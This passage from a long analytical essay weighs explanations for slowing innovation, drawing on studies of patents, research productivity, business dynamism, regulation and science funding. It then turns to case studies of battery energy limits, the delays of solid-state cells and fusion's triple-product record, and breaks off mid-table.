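Some of the boom may reflect a change in what companies chose to patent. FS adds up a patent's similarities to every later patent in the period. If software companies start patenting work they would once have left unpatented, earlier software patents will resemble more later ones and score higher, even if they were no more influential. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Adjusting for each year's average does not solve it, because the change affects one field more than others. Firms in the information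 sector, which includes software, produced 37 percent of breakthroughs in the last decade of the data, while manufacturers' share fell from 73 percent in the 1970s to 12 percent.

### Whether patents measure ideas

Firms keep many inventions secret instead of patenting them, and Fort and colleagues accept that these unpatented ideas could be getting harder to find. They argue against the possibility that firms have also begun to patent weaker ideas, because this would have weakened the link between patents and growth, which instead became stronger.

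This answer is only partly convincing, because a firm can grow by taking customers from its rivals. A patent that mainly keeps competitors out could raise its owner's sales without making the economy more productive. Asterisk also notes that an earlier draft of the study showed a fall in the average patent's stock-market value.

In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) estimated, without using patents, how much research adds to the output of US manufacturers. They found that the return on an extra dollar of accumulated research had roughly doubled since the 1970s. They argue that productivity growth did not rise too because innovations now become obsolete sooner, as when the spreadsheet program Lotus 1-2-3 replaced VisiCalc.

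They assume that firms invest in research until its return just covers its cost. For each dollar invested, the annual cost is roughly the interest rate plus the share of the resulting knowledge that loses its commercial value that year. If the return is 20 percent and interest is 5 percent, knowledge must lose 15 percent of its value a year. If the return then doubles to 40 percent and interest falls to 3 percent, the annual loss must be 37 percent. Research can then be more profitable for each firm while adding less to lasting productivity. The evidence for faster obsolescence is indirect because it depends on this model of how firms invest.

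Fort and colleagues disagree with Bloom and his co-authors partly because they count patents, an absolute measure of progress, while Bloom's team measures percentage growth. The two studies conflict only if each patent represents a fixed percentage improvement. Bloom and his co-authors noted that patent statistics for most of the twentieth century were consistent with this. But research spending in Fort and colleagues' data nearly tripled while patents per dollar rose 1.5-fold. Firms were therefore producing about four times as many patents a year, yet economic growth did not quadruple. Either the average patent now represents a smaller improvement, as Bloom and his co-authors' account implies, or something prevents its benefits from spreading to other firms, as Fort and colleagues suggest.

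### Why better firms might not grow

An economy becomes more productive when its best firms expand, even if no firm improves. Suppose two firms of equal size have productivity levels of 120 and 80, for an average of 100. If the better firm grows to 70 percent of the industry, the average rises to 108. If it reaches only 60 percent, the average is 104.

The rate at which jobs move between American businesses has fallen for decades. In *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2020) attributed this to firms that became more productive hiring fewer extra workers than similar firms once did. They also found that firms' fortunes had become more varied, which ruled out the explanation that jobs moved less because firms had become more alike. In a 2018 draft, they estimated that the response of young high-tech firms to changes in their productivity after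 2000 was half to two-thirds of its peak in the 1990s.

The effect on productivity is less certain. In an earlier draft, Decker and colleagues conceded that job movement and the creation of new firms also fell during the 1990s, when productivity surged. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* objects that the years after 2000 include the Great Recession, which could have made firms slow to hire for other reasons. The 2018 draft called the weaker response a significant drag on productivity, but the published version calls the evidence for a drag "suggestive".

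Akcigit and Ates (2023), in *What Happened to US Business Dynamism?*, studied why weaker firms fail to catch up with the leaders in their industries. They built a model of firms competing to innovate and used it to compare four possible causes, which the Becker Friedman Institute lists as corporate taxes, research subsidies, the cost of starting a firm and the spread of knowledge. A slower spread of knowledge from leaders to other firms explained most of the decline in competition. This slower spread reduces growth because followers learn less and leaders, under less pressure, have less reason to innovate.

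Akcigit and Ates report that the firms with the most patents own a growing share of all patents and seem to use them to keep knowledge from spreading. This would explain how patents could increase while growth did not. However, their model represents the spread of knowledge as the rate at which followers catch up. Asterisk points out that this rate could fall for other reasons, so the model identifies the problem better than it explains the cause.

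Other evidence suggests knowledge spreads more easily than it used to. Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* (2022) describes a study of 800,000 papers that American companies published between 1980 and 2015, which found that firms increasingly cited their competitors' patents. But a firm can know about a rival's invention without having the skill or legal right to copy it.

ITIF's *No, Market Leaders Are Not Driving Declines in Innovation and Economic Dynamism* (2024) argues that a wider gap between leading firms and their followers can be healthy, since the leaders pull ahead by inventing better products and processes. That could explain the gap, but it could not explain slower growth across the economy.

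The gap between leading firms and the rest also helps distinguish this explanation from a physical limit. A limit would stop the leaders first while the rest kept catching up, so the gap should narrow. A widening gap suggests that the leaders still have room to improve and that something is holding the others back. The comparison works best within one industry and on one measure of performance, because a firm can also lead through better marketing or management.

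### Regulation and entrenched interests

In *Where Is My Flying Car?*, J. Storrs Hall blames regulation and hostility to energy use for much of the stagnation since about 1970. He argues that cheap, abundant energy would have made many promised technologies practical, including flying cars, and that regulation held back nuclear power in particular. Works in Progress likewise argues that politics kept nuclear power from spreading.

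Comparing countries is a good way to test Hall's view, because they have different regulations but face the same physical limits. If one country builds a type of reactor quickly and cheaply while another takes decades, physics can't be the obstacle. Wages, experience and financing also differ between countries, so a change in costs or construction times after one country changed its rules would be better evidence that regulation was to blame. If a technology fails everywhere, regulation is a less likely explanation unless the rules are similar everywhere.

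According to ECGI, the Oxford professor Carl Frey argues in his book *How Progress Ends* that progress can stop or reverse when powerful companies and governments block ideas that threaten them. He sees a historical tension between decentralised innovation and centralised bureaucracy, and thinks both the United States and China may be heading for stagnation.

If both countries did stagnate, comparing them could not show whether Frey's explanation or a physical limit was responsible. A better test would be whether a technology advances after incumbents lose their power to block it, for example when a government ends a monopoly. If newcomers with the same knowledge then quickly exceed the previous level of performance, the limit was institutional. If they stop at the same level, a physical or practical limit becomes more likely.

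### How governments fund science

Critics of science funding argue that talented researchers spend too much time competing for money and prestige. Works in Progress cites studies in which scientists spent nearly half their time on grant applications. Scientists also advance by publishing papers that other scientists cite, whether or not the work is useful or true. These problems matter more as universities grow. The teaching staff of universities in the United States rose from 80,000 in the 1930s to more than 1.5 million.

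Grant applications can explain only a small part of the fall in research productivity. If they take half of a scientist's time, abolishing them would at most double research time, but Bloom and his co-authors estimate that research productivity fell 41-fold across the American economy. It also fell 18-fold for computer chips, even though the companies studied mostly paid for their own research. Poor public funding could still have reduced the basic science that companies draw on. Problems specific to the United States are unlikely to be the main cause, since research productivity also fell among German and Chinese firms.

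There is better evidence that institutions affect which ideas scientists pursue. Works in Progress describes research which found that after eminent life scientists died unexpectedly, their collaborators published less, while newcomers entered the field and produced work that was unusually likely to be influential. The laws of nature had not changed, so at least some of these discoveries could probably have been made earlier.

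The essay also argues that the Howard Hughes Medical Institute produces more innovative research because it funds people instead of projects, for long periods and with little paperwork. Some of its success may come from choosing exceptional scientists. A funder could test this by randomly assigning comparable researchers in the same field to the two kinds of grant. If the technology they were working on had reached a physical limit, neither group could make it perform better.

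## Batteries: steady gains and the long wait for solid-state cells

Batteries are a good test of these explanations because chemists can calculate how much energy a pair of materials could store and compare that with what the cells on sale actually store. The energy that rechargeable batteries store per kilogram has risen steadily, and they have become much cheaper. But the usual lithium-ion design is now fairly close to the limit of what it can store, and the solid-state cells that could replace it are years late.

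### How much energy a cell can hold

A lithium-ion cell has two electrodes separated by an electrolyte, a liquid that lets ions through but blocks electrons. Charging moves lithium ions out of the cathode, usually a metal oxide, and into the anode, usually graphite. When the cell powers a device, the ions return through the electrolyte, while the electrons must travel through the device.

The energy a cell stores is the charge that moves between its electrodes multiplied by the voltage, and both depend on the materials. A mole of lithium ions carries 26.8 ampere-hours of charge. Pasternack, in *Can QuantumScape and Factorial Energy mass-produce solid-state batteries?*, explains that graphite holds only one lithium ion for every six carbon atoms. Six moles of carbon weigh 72 grams, so graphite can store at most 26.8/72 ampere-hours per gram, or 372 milliampere-hours (mAh). A nickel-based cathode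 would store about 275 mAh per gram if it gave up all its lithium, but its crystal structure would then break down, so manufacturers use about 200.

A lithium-ion cell's voltage, about 3.7 volts, depends on how much more strongly the cathode binds lithium than the anode does. Some cathodes give a higher voltage, but ordinary liquid electrolytes start to decompose much above 4.3 volts.

Specific energy is the energy stored per unit of mass, in watt-hours per kilogram (Wh/kg). For the two electrode materials together it is

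specific energy = V / (1/C + 1/A)

where V is the voltage and C and A are the capacities of the cathode and anode. A kilogram of cathode releases 200 ampere-hours, which at 3.7 volts is 740 watt-hours. Holding that charge takes 200/372, or 0.54, kilograms of graphite. The two materials weigh 1.54 kilograms and therefore store about 480 Wh/kg. Metal foils, electrolyte and casing add weight but store nothing, which brings a good cell down to about 300.

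A pure lithium anode needs no graphite to hold the ions, so its capacity is about 3,860 mAh per gram, ten times that of a graphite anode. A kilogram of cathode then needs only 0.05 kilograms of anode, and the pair stores about 700 Wh/kg. This is less than 50% more than the pair stores with a graphite anode, because the cathode made up two-thirds of that pair's weight. Even an anode that weighed nothing would only raise the total to 740 Wh/kg.

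AZoM's *Unlocking the Microscopic Origins of Dendrite Formation in Solid-State Batteries* (2026) gives theoretical figures for whole cells with a similar cathode: 314 Wh/kg with graphite and 454 with lithium metal. The gain is 45 percent, about the same as in the calculation above, though the article calls it nearly double.

Larger gains would require a different cathode. In 2011 chemists calculated the theoretical energy of 1,172 combinations of materials. Lithium with fluorine ranked first and lithium with oxygen second, at about ten times the energy of the lithium-ion batteries of the time. The table shows the same kind of calculation for the best-known candidates, counting only the materials that react.

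| Anode and cathode | Voltage | Theoretical specific energy, Wh/kg |
|---|---|---|
| Graphite and nickel-based oxide | 3.7 | 480 |
| Lithium and nickel-based oxide | 3.7 | 700 |
| Lithium and sulphur | 2.2 | 2,600 |
| Lithium and oxygen (forming lithium peroxide) | 3.0 | 3,500 |
| Lithium and fluorine | 6.1 | 6,300 |

Practical cells fall far short of the last three figures. Sulphur barely conducts electricity, so it needs a lot of added carbon, and some of the compounds it forms dissolve in the electrolyte. In a lithium–oxygen cell, the solid that forms during discharge clogs the cathode, and moisture from the air reacts with the lithium. Fluorine is a toxic gas that corrodes almost all materials.

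Petrol stores about 12,000 Wh/kg, partly because a car takes the oxygen from the air and releases the exhaust. With the weight of the oxygen included, the figure is only about 2,700 Wh/kg, less than the equivalent figure for lithium and oxygen. An engine that turns 30 percent of petrol's energy into motion still gets 3,600 Wh from each kilogram. To match that, a battery driving a motor of 90 percent efficiency would have to store 4,000 Wh/kg. This is more than a lithium–oxygen cell could store even if its casing weighed nothing, so a battery will probably never be as light as a tank of petrol.

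### Three percent a year

Over the 60 years to 2011, the energy density of rechargeable batteries rose by about 3 percent a year, a nearly sixfold gain. That is the slowest rate in Basnet and Magee's range for different technologies. By 2011 lithium-ion batteries stored about 210 Wh/kg. At 3 percent a year, they would have reached 299 Wh/kg by 2023. *A 700 W⋅h⋅kg−1 Rechargeable Pouch Type Lithium Battery* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) puts advanced practical cells at around 300 Wh/kg, so on these figures progress has continued at about the same rate.

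Progress at this rate is easy to overlook. Someone who replaces a phone every three years gets a battery that stores about 9 percent more energy for its weight, and a brighter screen or a faster chip can use up the extra energy.

Li and colleagues built a rechargeable laboratory cell that stored 711 Wh/kg, more than twice as much as the best practical cells. They combined a thin lithium-metal anode with a cathode rich in lithium and manganese, packed the electrodes densely and used very little electrolyte. The new cathode was essential, because a cell with a cathode of 200 mAh per gram at 3.7 volts could not have reached 711 Wh/kg even with a perfect casing.

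That cell was not a product, because a car battery must also last about a thousand charges, and the choices that save weight tend to shorten a cell's life. A thin anode has little spare lithium to replace what side reactions consume. A small amount of electrolyte dries up sooner. Charging and discharging over a wide range of voltages, as Li and colleagues did, strains the cathode. To keep 80 percent of its capacity after 1,000 charges, a cell with no spare lithium can lose no more than 0.022 percent of its lithium each time. If it lost 0.1 percent, only 37 percent would remain.

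### Falling prices

Batteries have become cheaper much faster than they have become lighter. Ziegler and Trancik (2020), in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, reconciled 25 data series on the cost or price of lithium-ion cells. Earlier studies had disagreed so much that simple projections from their data had cells reaching $75 per kilowatt-hour (kWh) anywhere between 2009 and 2027. Ziegler and Trancik found that prices, adjusted for inflation, had fallen by about 97 percent since Sony began selling the first lithium-ion cells in 1991. Between 1992 and 2016, prices fell by 13 percent a year, or 20 percent with each doubling of the market's cumulative size.

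Phone and car makers value a kilowatt-hour more in a small battery than in a big one. When Ziegler and Trancik counted energy density as part of what buyers were paying for, the annual price decline increased to 17 percent. The increase implies that energy per litre grew by about 5 percent a year. The two researchers also found that prices fell by 40 percent with each doubling of cumulative patent filings. A steady annual decline therefore required an exponentially growing number of patents, much as Bloom and his co-authors would expect.

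Part of the price fall came from the gains in energy density. In *How quickly can sodium-ion learn?*, Yao, Benson and Chueh (2024) estimated separate learning rates for the materials in a cell and found that all were lower than the 21 percent for whole cells. Engineers made up the difference by designing cells that needed less material for each kilowatt-hour.

Yao and colleagues also argue that battery prices can't fall below the cost of minerals such as lithium and nickel, however much experience manufacturers gain. They forecast that cells with a lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cathode, which contains no nickel or cobalt, would cost $51 per kWh in 2030 if lithium cost just under $22,000 a tonne, and $45 if it cost about half as much. They think a simple learning curve is too optimistic in projecting that the price will fall almost to the cost of the minerals by 2050.

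The longest price series for complete battery packs comes from the research firm BloombergNEF. Its head of clean transport, McKerracher, gives an average of $1,474 per kWh in 2010 and $108 in 2025. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributes the latest part of that fall to excess factory capacity, fierce competition and the shift to LFP.

In 2026 the average price of a battery pack rose 5 percent to $117 per kilowatt-hour, from $111 in 2026 dollars. Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026) notes that this was only the second increase since 2010, after one in 2022. Prices for grid storage batteries rose 23 percent to $89, because demand in China exceeded the supply of LFP cells, while prices for electric car packs rose 2 percent to $104. Tariffs and the cost of local production pushed North American prices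 up 16 percent to $145, compared with $88 in China.

None of these causes involves a physical limit, and some are already fading. Lu (2026), in *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？*, quotes an executive at the energy company Envision who says lithium carbonate has fallen from a peak of about 210,000 yuan a tonne to around 80,000. BloombergNEF expects pack prices to fall again in 2027, though the head of its battery supply-chain research told Kothari, in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, that future declines would be more gradual than past ones. Even after the increase, packs cost 92 percent less than in 2010, an average fall of about 15 percent a year, according to figures in EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026).

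### What solid-state cells promise

A solid-state cell replaces most or all of the liquid electrolyte with a solid, such as a ceramic or a polymer. The liquid in ordinary cells is flammable, so a solid electrolyte should be safer. The gain in specific energy comes from the lithium-metal anode that a solid electrolyte is supposed to make practical. The electrolyte itself stores no energy, and many ceramics are denser than the liquid.

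Pasternack puts typical rechargeable cells at up to about 250 Wh/kg. The American company QuantumScape, which uses a ceramic, claims up to 301 Wh/kg, and its rival Factorial, which uses a polymer, claims 391. By weight, QuantumScape's cell is only about level with the best conventional ones. Its main advantage is its compactness, with 844 Wh per litre compared with Factorial's 748.

A car with a 75 kWh battery needs 300 kilograms of cells at 250 Wh/kg but only 192 kilograms at 391 Wh/kg. Saving 108 kilograms would help a two-tonne car modestly, but it would matter far more in an aircraft.

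### How lithium filaments short-circuit a cell

When a cell with a lithium-metal anode charges, lithium ions turn into metal at the anode. If the metal builds up unevenly, it can form filaments called dendrites, which grow through the electrolyte until they touch the cathode and short-circuit the cell. MIT News describes dendrites as a major obstacle to battery development since the 1970s. A graphite anode largely avoids the problem because it stores the ions between its layers of carbon.

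Dendrites get through hard ceramics too, although engineers had hoped that ceramics would block them because lithium is a very soft metal. The Max Planck Society's *Expanding the lifespan of solid-state batteries* sets out two explanations. Pressure may build up in lithium that has filled a small crack and force the crack open. Alternatively, electrons may leak along the boundaries between the ceramic's crystals and turn ions inside the electrolyte into specks of metal, which later join up.

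The second process should leave lithium ahead of the dendrite's tip. Researchers from the Max Planck Institute for Sustainable Materials and Shanghai Jiao Tong University looked for this lithium in a type of ceramic called a garnet, keeping their samples cold and in a vacuum so that air and the microscope's beam would not alter them. The institute's *Understanding the short circuit in solid-state batteries* reports that they found none. They calculated that pressure in the lithium was enough to crack the ceramic, and compared this to a jet of water cutting into rock. The university's *SJTU-MPI collaboration reveals mechanically driven lithium dendrite growth mechanism in solid-state batteries* (2026) adds that the researchers propose controlling defects in the ceramic to reduce short circuits.

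Fincher and colleagues at MIT measured the stress around dendrites as they grew through a translucent ceramic garnet. Faster growth came with less stress, though it should have come with more if pressure alone broke the ceramic. At low currents, the garnet broke at roughly the stress its normal strength would predict, but at higher currents it broke much more easily. Images at nearly atomic scale showed that the current had set off chemical reactions that made the ceramic brittle.

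The two studies suggest that pressure opens the crack while the current weakens the material around it. That is a problem for fast charging, which needs high currents. Both teams worked with garnets, so their results may not hold for the sulphide electrolytes that several carmakers have chosen.

*Discovery helps explain why solid-state batteries often fail* (Winn, 2026) reports that tiny electrical imbalances between the crystals of an electrolyte also hurt a battery's performance, and that researchers still disagree about exactly how dendrites form. *Mechanical strength of lithium dendrites* (Canter, 2026) reports tests in which researchers stretched individual dendrites until they snapped. The dendrites were brittle and much stronger than ordinary lithium, probably because a hard crust covers them. Soft lithium can crack a ceramic if it has nowhere else to go, but stronger lithium would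 make the damage easier to explain.

The most encouraging result came in August 2026 from SLAC, a US national laboratory, and Stanford University. SLAC (2026) reports that researchers found a way to track dendrites and suppress them by compressing the electrolyte, which made the dendrites grow sideways instead of straight across to the cathode. *Mechanical compression prevents short circuits in solid-state batteries* (Das) reports that cells survived thousands of charges. If a car battery needed heavy clamps to do the same, their weight would offset some of the weight saved. But the experiment is good evidence that no law of nature makes dendrites unavoidable, and that they are a problem of mechanics and materials that engineers can work on.

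### Promised dates and what happened

Solid-state batteries have a long record of missed deadlines. The Next Web (2022) reported that QuantumScape planned series production in 2024. The company had sent carmakers its first samples by late 2022. But Mobility Engineering Technology's *Can Solid-State Batteries Commercialize by 2030?* notes that by January 2024, QuantumScape's backer Volkswagen was reported to be talking to another supplier because of delays. QuantumScape now makes cells on a pilot line. According to Pasternack, the company has spent 15 years on the technology and has an accumulated deficit of more than $3.9 billion.

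Toyota promises its first solid-state cars in 2027 or 2028, according to TechRadar's *Toyota says it will launch the world’s first solid-state EVs in 2027*. EVXL's *Toyota Promises 40-Year Solid-State EV Batteries By 2028* (2025) reports that this promise follows a decade of delays. It also reports that the Chinese carmaker Chery claimed a 600 Wh/kg prototype and planned mass production in 2027.

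Live in the Future's *8 Companies Promised Solid-State Batteries by 2025. Zero Delivered* (2026) lists more of these promises and calculates an average delay of 4.1 years. The article is unsigned, and the average is unreliable because it covers five companies, only three of which are given a delay in years. The article's individual dates are more useful, and the table includes those for Toyota's first target, CATL's first target, Chery's present plans and Donut Lab.

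| Company | Earlier promise | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Toyota | Demonstration at the 2020 Olympics | First cars promised for 2027 or 2028 |
| QuantumScape | Series production in 2024 | Pilot line |
| CATL | Mass production in 2025–2026 | Limited production planned for 2027 |
| Chery | Mass production in 2027 | Test vehicles planned for late 2026 |
| Donut Lab | Motorcycles in early 2026 | Missed the date |

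QuantumScape's chief technology officer, Tim Holme, told Pasternack that he sees a headline about a battery breakthrough roughly once a week, and that "approximately zero of those have come true". Donut Lab, a Finnish start-up, said its solid-state cell had about twice the energy density of typical lithium-ion cells. Pasternack reports that in June 2026 the battery researcher Ryan Hughes and outside experts presented evidence that Donut Lab's cell was a conventional one with liquid inside.

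*Solid-State Production Timelines* (Hawkins, 2026) compared the claims of five leading programmes with what they had demonstrated. All five had working cells in a laboratory or a test vehicle, but none had a large factory making them for sale. Hawkins concludes that the delays come from scaling up manufacturing, not from the chemistry of the cells.

Manufacturing and chemistry problems are hard to separate in solid-state cells, because a bigger cell has more places where a dendrite can start. If one square centimetre of electrolyte in 10,000 contained a flaw that would let a dendrite through, a small cell with 100 square centimetres of electrolyte would have a 99 percent chance of being free of such flaws. A large car cell might have 10,000 square centimetres, stacked in many layers, which would reduce the chance to 37 percent. The same material could therefore work well in a laboratory and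 fail in a car. Manufacturers can solve the problem by making the electrolyte more uniform or by using chemistry to find one that tolerates flaws.

### The position in late 2026

LG Energy Solution, one of the biggest battery makers, is also concerned about large cells. Its North American president, Robert Lee, told reporters that small solid-state cells already reach a good energy density but that most companies struggle with very large ones. He expects the technology to reach smartphones "probably a decade" before electric cars, Popa (2026) reports in *The company that just opened America's newest battery plant says solid-state cars*.

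CATL, the world's largest battery maker, is nearly as cautious. *China wants solid-state batteries in use by 2030* (Popa, 2026) reports that CATL's chairman, Robin Zeng, rated all-solid-state batteries at four on a scale where nine means ready for vehicle production. He saw very little chance of putting them in a million cars before 2030. The Chinese government's plan, published in September, sets 2030 as the date for the first large-scale use.

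Johnson (2026), in *CATL pushes ahead with 20 Ah solid-state EV batteries*, reports that CATL has advanced to cells of 20 ampere-hours and is aiming for 500 Wh/kg. This target is above AZoM's theoretical 454 Wh/kg for lithium metal with a conventional nickel-based cathode, so CATL will probably need a better cathode as well as a working solid electrolyte, or a much lighter cell design.

Its rival BYD plans to introduce its first solid-state car in 2027, and one of its executives claims that the company leads the field (Johnson, 2026, *BYD is 'leading' the solid-state battery race*). Picone (2026), in *BYD's Cutting-Edge EV Battery Tech Is Finally Ready To Hit The Road*, says the cells will use a sulphide electrolyte. Sulphides react with moisture, so factories have to keep the air much drier than for ordinary cells. BYD could meet its 2027 date with a few expensive cars and still be years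 from mass production.

QuantumScape's ceramic needs a new production process, while Factorial designed its cells to be made on much of the industry's existing equipment. A Mercedes prototype has driven almost 750 miles on Factorial's cells, and Stellantis is testing them in a Dodge. These prototypes show that the cells can power a car, but they contain too few cells to measure how many in a million will fail.

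The Taiwanese company ProLogium has gone further than most. Popa reports that it makes about 6,000 packs a year and that the testing firm TÜV Rheinland measured its cells at 381 Wh/kg. ProLogium began building a factory in Dunkirk, France, in February 2026. The factory should produce 0.8 gigawatt-hours of batteries in 2028 and 12 in 2032, enough for about 11,000 cars and 160,000 cars respectively at 75 kWh per car.

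Some carmakers doubt that they need solid-state batteries. Autocar's *Solid-state battery round-up* quotes the technology chief of Mercedes as saying that they "may not be necessary" because ordinary lithium-ion cells have improved so much. The 45 percent gain from a lithium-metal anode equals about 13 years of progress at 3 percent a year. Each year of delay reduces that advantage, as long as conventional cells keep improving.

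### Why the wait has been so long

Chemistry limits conventional cells, which can't keep improving for much longer without new materials. Typical cells store about 250 Wh/kg and the best about 300, while AZoM puts the theoretical maximum for a whole cell with a graphite anode at 314. The typical cell could therefore improve by a factor of 1.26, which would take about eight years at 3 percent a year, and the best cells have almost no room left to improve. Adding silicon to the graphite raises the maximum because silicon holds more lithium, but silicon also swells as it charges and can crack.

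A cell with a lithium-metal anode could store up to 1.8 times as much energy per kilogram as a typical cell, a gain that would take about 20 years at the old pace. Cells that store more than 380 Wh/kg already exist, so the delay in selling them widely comes from engineering. Manufacturers have yet to show that they can make large cells cheaply, in great numbers and with few enough flaws to survive years of charging. Their missed deadlines are weak evidence of a physical limit, though they do give good reason to think company forecasts are too optimistic.

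Expectations explain the rest of the wait. In 2011 researchers thought that electric cars would need batteries of 500 to 700 Wh/kg, which would have required a breakthrough. No such battery reached the market, but carmakers sold millions of electric cars with cells of half that energy or less, helped by a steep fall in prices. Weight hardly matters for grid storage, and the cheap LFP cells that utilities already buy would be hard to improve on with solid-state ones. Long-distance electric aircraft still need the breakthrough because they have to lift their batteries.

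## Fusion power: what has delayed it

Governments have funded fusion research since the 1950s, but no fusion machine has supplied electricity to a grid. The physics has advanced a long way, and in 2022 a laser experiment in California released more energy than its lasers had delivered to the target. The causes of the delay are easier to tell apart than in most fields, because physicists have known since 1955 what conditions a reactor needs and can compare every experiment with them.

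### How fusion releases energy

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones. Most designs use two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, because they fuse at the lowest temperature. Each reaction produces a neutron, which carries 80 percent of the energy, and a helium nucleus, or alpha particle, which carries the rest. A kilogram of this fuel releases nearly eight million times as much energy as a kilogram of petrol.

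Both nuclei have a positive charge and repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide at very high speed. That takes a temperature of more than 100 million degrees, at which the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from its nuclei. Physicists measure plasma temperatures in kiloelectronvolts (keV), and 1 keV is about 11.6 million degrees.

No solid container could hold such a plasma, so researchers use two other methods. Magnetic machines use strong fields to keep the plasma away from the walls. The most successful type is the doughnut-shaped tokamak. Laser machines crush a tiny capsule of fuel so fast that much of it can fuse before it flies apart.

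### The Lawson criterion and the triple product

A plasma constantly loses heat, and something has to replace it. Neutrons have no charge, so they escape the magnetic field, but alpha particles are charged and stay inside, where they heat the plasma. If they replace all the lost heat, the plasma needs no outside heating, a condition physicists call ignition. In 1955 the British physicist John Lawson worked out how hot, dense and well insulated a plasma would have to be, requirements known as the Lawson criterion.

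The energy confinement time measures how well the plasma is insulated. It is the heat in the plasma divided by the rate at which heat leaks out. A plasma with a confinement time of a tenth of a second can still last for minutes if heaters keep replacing the heat it loses.

Suppose a plasma at 15 keV contains 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, about 250,000 times fewer particles than air. Each cubic metre holds about 0.72 megajoules of heat. Alpha particles supply about 0.38 megawatts, and the plasma radiates away about 0.02 megawatts, so it can leak at most 0.36 megawatts without cooling. Ignition therefore needs an energy confinement time, which is the heat divided by the leakage rate, of about 0.72/0.36, or two, seconds.

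The triple product is density times temperature times energy confinement time, here 10²⁰ × 15 × 2, or 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³. The general formula for ignition is

nTτ = 3T² / (⟨σv⟩E/4 − C√T)

where n is the density, T the temperature, τ the energy confinement time, ⟨σv⟩ a measure of how readily the nuclei fuse at that temperature, E the energy of an alpha particle and C a constant for the radiation. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, calculate that the required value is lowest at 14 keV, where it is 2.9 × 10²¹. Real plasmas need somewhat more, because they are cooler at the edge and contain impurities.

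Density and confinement time can make up for each other, so a plasma with twice the density needs only half the confinement time. But neither can make up for a temperature below 4.3 keV, because the plasma then radiates energy faster than alpha particles supply it.

Fusion gain (Q) is the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the fuel. At ignition, Q is infinite because the plasma needs no outside energy. A magnetic fusion power plant could run at a finite Q, without reaching ignition. Breaking even (Q = 1) requires a triple product of at least 4.6 × 10²⁰, about a sixth of the value for ignition.

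### Fast progress until the 1990s, then a pause

The table lists the triple product for some of the leading tokamaks. The figures come from Wurzel and Hsu (2025), *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, and the last two rows are projections.

| Year | Machine | Temperature, keV | Nuclei per m³ | Confinement time, seconds | Triple product, keV·s/m³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
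| 1969 | T-3, Soviet Union | 0.3 | 2.25 × 10¹⁹ | 0.003 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1976 | PLT, United States | 1.54 | 5.2 × 10¹⁹ | 0.04 | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1984 | Alcator C, United States | 1.5 | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 0.052 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| 1991 | JET, Britain | 18.6 | 4.1 × 10¹⁹ | 0.8 | 6.1 × 10²⁰ |
| 1995 | TFTR, United States | 43 | 6.6 × 10¹⁹ | 0.28 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ |
| 2021 | JET, Britain | 11 | 8.5 × 10¹⁹ | 0.23 | 2.2 × 10²⁰ |
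| 2027 | SPARC, United States | 20 | 4 × 10²⁰ | 0.77 | 6.2 × 10²¹ |
| 2039 | ITER, France | 20 | 1 × 10²⁰ | 3.7 | 7.4 × 10²¹ |

Between 1969 and 1995, the record triple product in a tokamak (plasma density times temperature times energy confinement time) rose about 40,000-fold. It doubled every 1.7 years, slightly faster than the number of transistors on a chip. The 1995 record was within a factor of four of the value needed for ignition, and no tokamak had beaten it by 2025.

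The 1995 figure overstates the performance of TFTR, a machine at Princeton. Its nuclei were far hotter than the ideal, which raised the triple product without a matching rise in the fusion rate, and the gain in that experiment was only 0.16. JET, a European machine in England, set the record gain for a tokamak, about 0.63, in 1997, when it produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 26 megawatts of heating.

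JET later set records for total energy, releasing 59 megajoules in a 2021 experiment and 69 megajoules in a 2023 experiment. The gains were only 0.33 and 0.37, but Wurzel and Hsu point out that neither campaign aimed for a record gain. The operators wanted longer pulses and practice for ITER, the much larger tokamak that an international partnership is building in southern France.

In their earlier paper, Wurzel and Hsu write that people commonly attribute the slowdown to the cost of the machines, which reached $3.5 billion for the National Ignition Facility, the laser laboratory in California, and more than $25 billion for ITER. The physics of heat loss helps explain why costs rose. If heat escapes from a plasma by diffusion, doubling the plasma's width makes the heat take four times as long to escape but increases the volume eightfold. If cost is proportional to volume, a fourfold gain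 in confinement time costs eight times as much.

Fusion's delays are an example of the rising difficulty that Bloom and his co-authors describe. If progress had reached a physical limit, successive larger machines would perform no better than the old ones. Nobody has yet finished a tokamak larger than JET that runs on deuterium and tritium, so the record has stayed flat since 1995 mostly because this has not been tested.

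### Laser fusion and the different kinds of gain

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, fires 192 laser beams into a small metal cylinder. The cylinder gives off X-rays, which blast away the surface of a fuel capsule and drive the rest inward. In December 2022 the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target, and the fuel released 3.15 megajoules (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2024). This was the first controlled experiment to release more fusion energy than the target received.

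Progress since then has been quick. Wurzel and Hsu list eight experiments with a gain above 1 by April 2025, when NIF reached 4.13 with a yield of 8.6 megajoules. NIF's gain had been below 0.01 in 2013 and rose more than 500-fold in under 12 years.

The record came from repeating a design that had yielded 5 megajoules in February 2025. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) attributes the improvement to a better-made target and better delivery of the laser light. Small imperfections therefore make a large difference to the yield, which is encouraging for physicists but makes it harder to mass-produce suitable targets.

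A gain above 1 at the target means that fusion releases more energy than the lasers deliver to the target, but this can still be far less than the electricity the lasers use. NIF's lasers waste most of that electricity, and most of their light never heats the fuel. The table shows the gain of the December 2022 experiment at each stage, calculated from energy figures in slides by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

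| Where the energy is measured | Energy in, megajoules | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for the lasers | 300–400 | about 0.01 |
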